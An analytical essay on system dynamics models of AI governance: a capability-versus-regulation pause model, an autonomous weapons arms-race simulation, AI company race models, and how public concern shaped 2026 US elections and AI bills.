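The team also made a very small model of how to stop a process that feeds on itself. It has a growing capacity, such as AI capability, and a limiter, such as regulation. The outcome depends on how quickly the gap between them produces more of the limiter, compared with how quickly it produces more capacity. These equations reproduce the behaviour that WillPetillo and colleagues report, but they are a reconstruction, and the team's own may differ:

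$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C - L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = k(C - L)$$

*C* is the capacity, *L* is the limiter, and *a* and *k* are the two rates. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at *a* − *k*. The table starts with a capacity of 20 and a limiter of 10, with *a* set to 0.5 per year.

| *k* | *k*/*a* | Gap after 10 years | Capacity after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
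| 0.25 | 0.5 | 122 | 244 | exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 70 | grows by 5 a year |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 52 | levels off at 70 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 30 | levels off at 30 |

When *k* is larger than *a*, capacity rises by a total of *aG*/(*k* − *a*), where *G* is the initial gap. Doubling both rates halves the time this takes but doesn't change the final level. This matches the team's finding that only the ratio of *k* to *a* affects the shape of the curve.

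A ratio above 1 eventually stops the growth, but possibly too late. At a ratio of 1.2, capacity rises by five times the initial gap before it levels off, and at 1.01 by a hundred times. The full model puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is "full AGI". Suppose capability is now at 0.5 and the limiter at 0.2, a gap of 0.3. Capability must then rise by less than 0.5 to level off below 1, which requires a ratio above 1.6.

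Waiting makes this much harder. If *a* is 0.3 a year and the limiter doesn't move for two years, capability reaches 0.75 and the gap grows to 0.55, so the ratio has to be above 3.2. After about 3.3 years capability reaches 1, and no ratio is high enough.

If regulators always respond to the gap as it was some time earlier, a ratio of 2 no longer guarantees that growth stops. With *a* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, a lag of more than about 1.2 years makes the gap swing up and down in ever larger waves. Lag matters because the team's main finding about the full model is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, each with delay and loss.

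Losses compound across steps, so if five steps each pass on 80% of the pressure they receive, only 33% of the original pressure gets through. The team looks for steps that could amplify the pressure. The public might overreact to an incident, or conclude from it that worse is coming, and politicians might do more than voters demand. If one step multiplied the pressure by 2.5 and the other four each passed on 80%, slightly more than 100% of the original pressure would get through.

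The team applies the same reasoning to transparency laws such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act. These laws could be valuable if they help governments respond sooner to the next incident, even though they may look too mild to matter.

### Scales, incidents and plausibility

Scoring everything from 0 to 1 simplifies the equations but makes the gap between two scores hard to interpret. If capability is 0.6 and control is 0.5, control falls short by 0.1. Another modeller could square the capability scores, which would still run from 0 to 1 with full AGI at 1. Capability would then be 0.36, and control would exceed it by 0.14, even though nothing about the world had changed. The scores would mean more if each corresponded to something observable, such as the length of task an AI can complete.

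The team also modeled incidents as a smooth rate, which it acknowledges is artificial because the events that anger the public are often sudden and make headlines. If a major incident happens once a decade on average, the simulation produces a tenth of one every year, and grievance builds steadily. But if such incidents strike at random, there is a 61% chance of none in the first five years. Regulation would then start later than in the simulation, perhaps with a sudden burst after the first disaster.

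A more basic problem is that the team reconsidered the logic behind any outcome that seemed implausible. Adjusting a model this way tends to make its results match the team's expectations, so the match is no evidence that either is right.

The team also did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings across reasonable ranges to see which results hold and which variables have the most effect. It cites limited time and software, and calls the analysis the natural next step. The team's claim that transparency and the speed of incident response are among the most powerful variables may well be right, but until someone runs the analysis, it rests on reading the diagram.

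WillPetillo and colleagues used system dynamics mainly to make their own assumptions explicit, and used the simulation's output to check that those assumptions were consistent. They defend the method by distinguishing this use from that of modellers who want the output itself. They report that having to calculate with assumptions they had never examined made them uncomfortable with those assumptions, whereas critics of such models often complain that precise numbers make vague ideas look settled.

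That argument supports building a model more strongly than it supports showing the graphs to somebody else. A policymaker who moves a slider sees the resulting curve, but not the doubts the modeller had over months of work. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues for using simulations in AI governance because they can reveal unintended consequences, even if they can't make predictions. But unintended consequences often look implausible at first, so a modeller needs either outside evidence or many runs with different settings to distinguish them from mistakes in the model.

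### A simulated arms race with 5,000 runs

In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) of the Dutch research institute TNO repeatedly ran a model of two imaginary nations competing in autonomous weapons. One nation is richer and ahead in technology, while the other is growing faster and demands less human control over its weapons.

Wilmes and van Waas's causal loop diagram shows a security dilemma. When one nation builds more autonomous systems, the other feels less safe and builds more of its own, which makes the first feel less safe. The simulation adds budgets, production times and technology quality. They ran it 5,000 times, each time for 30 simulated years with a different combination of settings, and counted an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years.

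| Strategy | Runs with an arms race | Races the richer nation wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Both nations cap autonomy | 29% | 12% |
| The richer nation hinders the other | 10% | 87% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | (no races) |

The paper's abstract says that most runs lead to arms races, which doesn't fit the 40% in its results.

The cap requires human approval before a system carries out its own suggestions. It makes races less common, but it also shifts competition from the quality of weapons to their number. A nation with better weapons needs fewer of them, so when the agreement prevents the two nations from competing on quality, they build more weapons instead. In *Modelling a race for autonomy*, the thesis behind the paper, Wilmes (2023) does not consider the reduction in races significant. A team relying on its own sense of plausibility might have thrown out a result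 like this.

The last row of the table, where the races disappear because both nations hinder each other, deserves more suspicion. Hindering a rival includes cutting off its supply of chips, luring away its scientists or even killing them. The model leaves out war, diplomacy and trade, as well as the chance that the sabotage fails. In the real world, killing a rival's scientists could start the conflict that the strategy was meant to avoid. Wilmes and van Waas warn that the consequences they left out could outweigh the benefits.

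The percentages aren't probabilities either, because they depend on the ranges from which the computer draws its settings. If races happened only when nations reacted within two years, drawing reaction times from one to six years would produce a race in 20% of runs, while drawing them from one to three years would produce one in 50%. The runs are more useful for finding the conditions that favour a race. Quick reactions are one such condition, so an outside party that gets both nations to wait before responding could help.

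Running the model more times doesn't remove the need for judgement, because many of its time delays are estimates and Wilmes and van Waas adjusted the curve for technological progress until the results looked acceptable. They also interviewed experts, though all were based in the Netherlands and most worked at TNO. Competition between nations doesn't affect how fast AI improves in this model, so it lacks the capability loop at the centre of the pause model.

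### Races between companies

*Winner Takes All?* (2026), an online article with interactive loop diagrams, asks whether one AI company could pull permanently ahead. It divides capability growth into four reinforcing loops:

- AI that writes code makes a company's engineers more productive.
- AI that runs its own experiments removes the wait for human researchers.
- Better models attract money, which buys computing power.
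- More users supply private data for training the next model.

Four balancing loops oppose them. Computing power is scarce, better models are harder to evaluate, rivals copy ideas, and customers choose cheaper models that are good enough. According to the article, as of May 2026 these loops were mostly holding and AI doing its own research was not yet self-sustaining. Its ratings, such as "strong" and "very strong", are not based on measurements.

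None of these brakes involves voters or lawmakers. This is a useful correction to the pause model, because limits on chips and electricity can slow AI even if Congress does nothing. But the two diagrams model different quantities. Copying is a balancing loop in *Winner Takes All?* because it shrinks the leader's advantage. It also spreads advances to every other company, so it may speed up AI as a whole. A modeller who moved that loop into the pause model without changing its sign could therefore get the effect backwards.

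Other race models calculate what each competitor would choose, so they have no feedback loops to draw. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and advance at a speed of 1. Those who ignore the procedures advance faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. A model like this explains why competition might reduce safety, whereas a loop diagram only shows the link as an arrow. However, the model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. If it also harmed everyone else, being careful would protect a developer less, because a rival could still cause one.

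UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms race to AGI. It suggests that the balance between innovation and catastrophic risk may depend as much on economics as on technology.

### From public concern to law in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 partly tested the pause model's grievance loop. The first part of the loop, public concern, is clearly present. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high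 priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

A single poll can't show what caused the concern, but this one does show that not all of it turns into political pressure. 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Voters who are worried but see no difference between the parties put little pressure on either.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue, and its count includes complaints about big technology companies in general as well as AI.

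Sources disagree about how much AI affected the result. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since a voter may care a lot about AI and choose the party they would have chosen anyway. If Hashim is right, the Democrats' large victory changed the prospects for AI law but was caused mainly by factors outside the feedback loop.

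The election was also a test of industry influence, though a poor one. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation, receives money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and that she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

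*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. But most Republicans backed by either side of the AI debate lost, so the party's poor results explain much of this. Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. After the election, companies can also influence a bill by lobbying the people who write it.

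In 2026, part of the AI industry funded support for regulation, although vested interests are an obstacle to regulation in the pause model. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that leaders of some AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

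Public anger turned into actual limits fastest through local ballots. Stan reports that 40 of 41 measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. These limits could slow AI more than many safety laws would, even though much of the anger behind them was about the cost of living. This supports the team's decision to include ordinary harms in the same feedback loop as fear of catastrophe. The limits will have less effect if companies build in other states or abroad.

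Federal law moved more slowly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal that one safety group considered too weak. Such a law may reduce regulation overall if the state rules it overrides are stricter. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee, but none of those had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

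The best-known of the bills is the FRONTIER Act, which was drawn from a broader AI bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require the largest developers to report serious incidents, assess catastrophic risks and accept independent audits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). These duties would help the government respond faster, which the pause team considers valuable, but they wouldn't directly slow AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models.

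A smooth curve leaves out the fixed thresholds that any such bill has to meet. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if the Democrats hold 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible, they need four Republicans. They also need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This is the shift towards rivalry that the pause team describes in its industry loop. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need eleven Republican senators instead of four. Public concern could therefore rise for a long time without producing any federal limit, and then produce a strict one within weeks.
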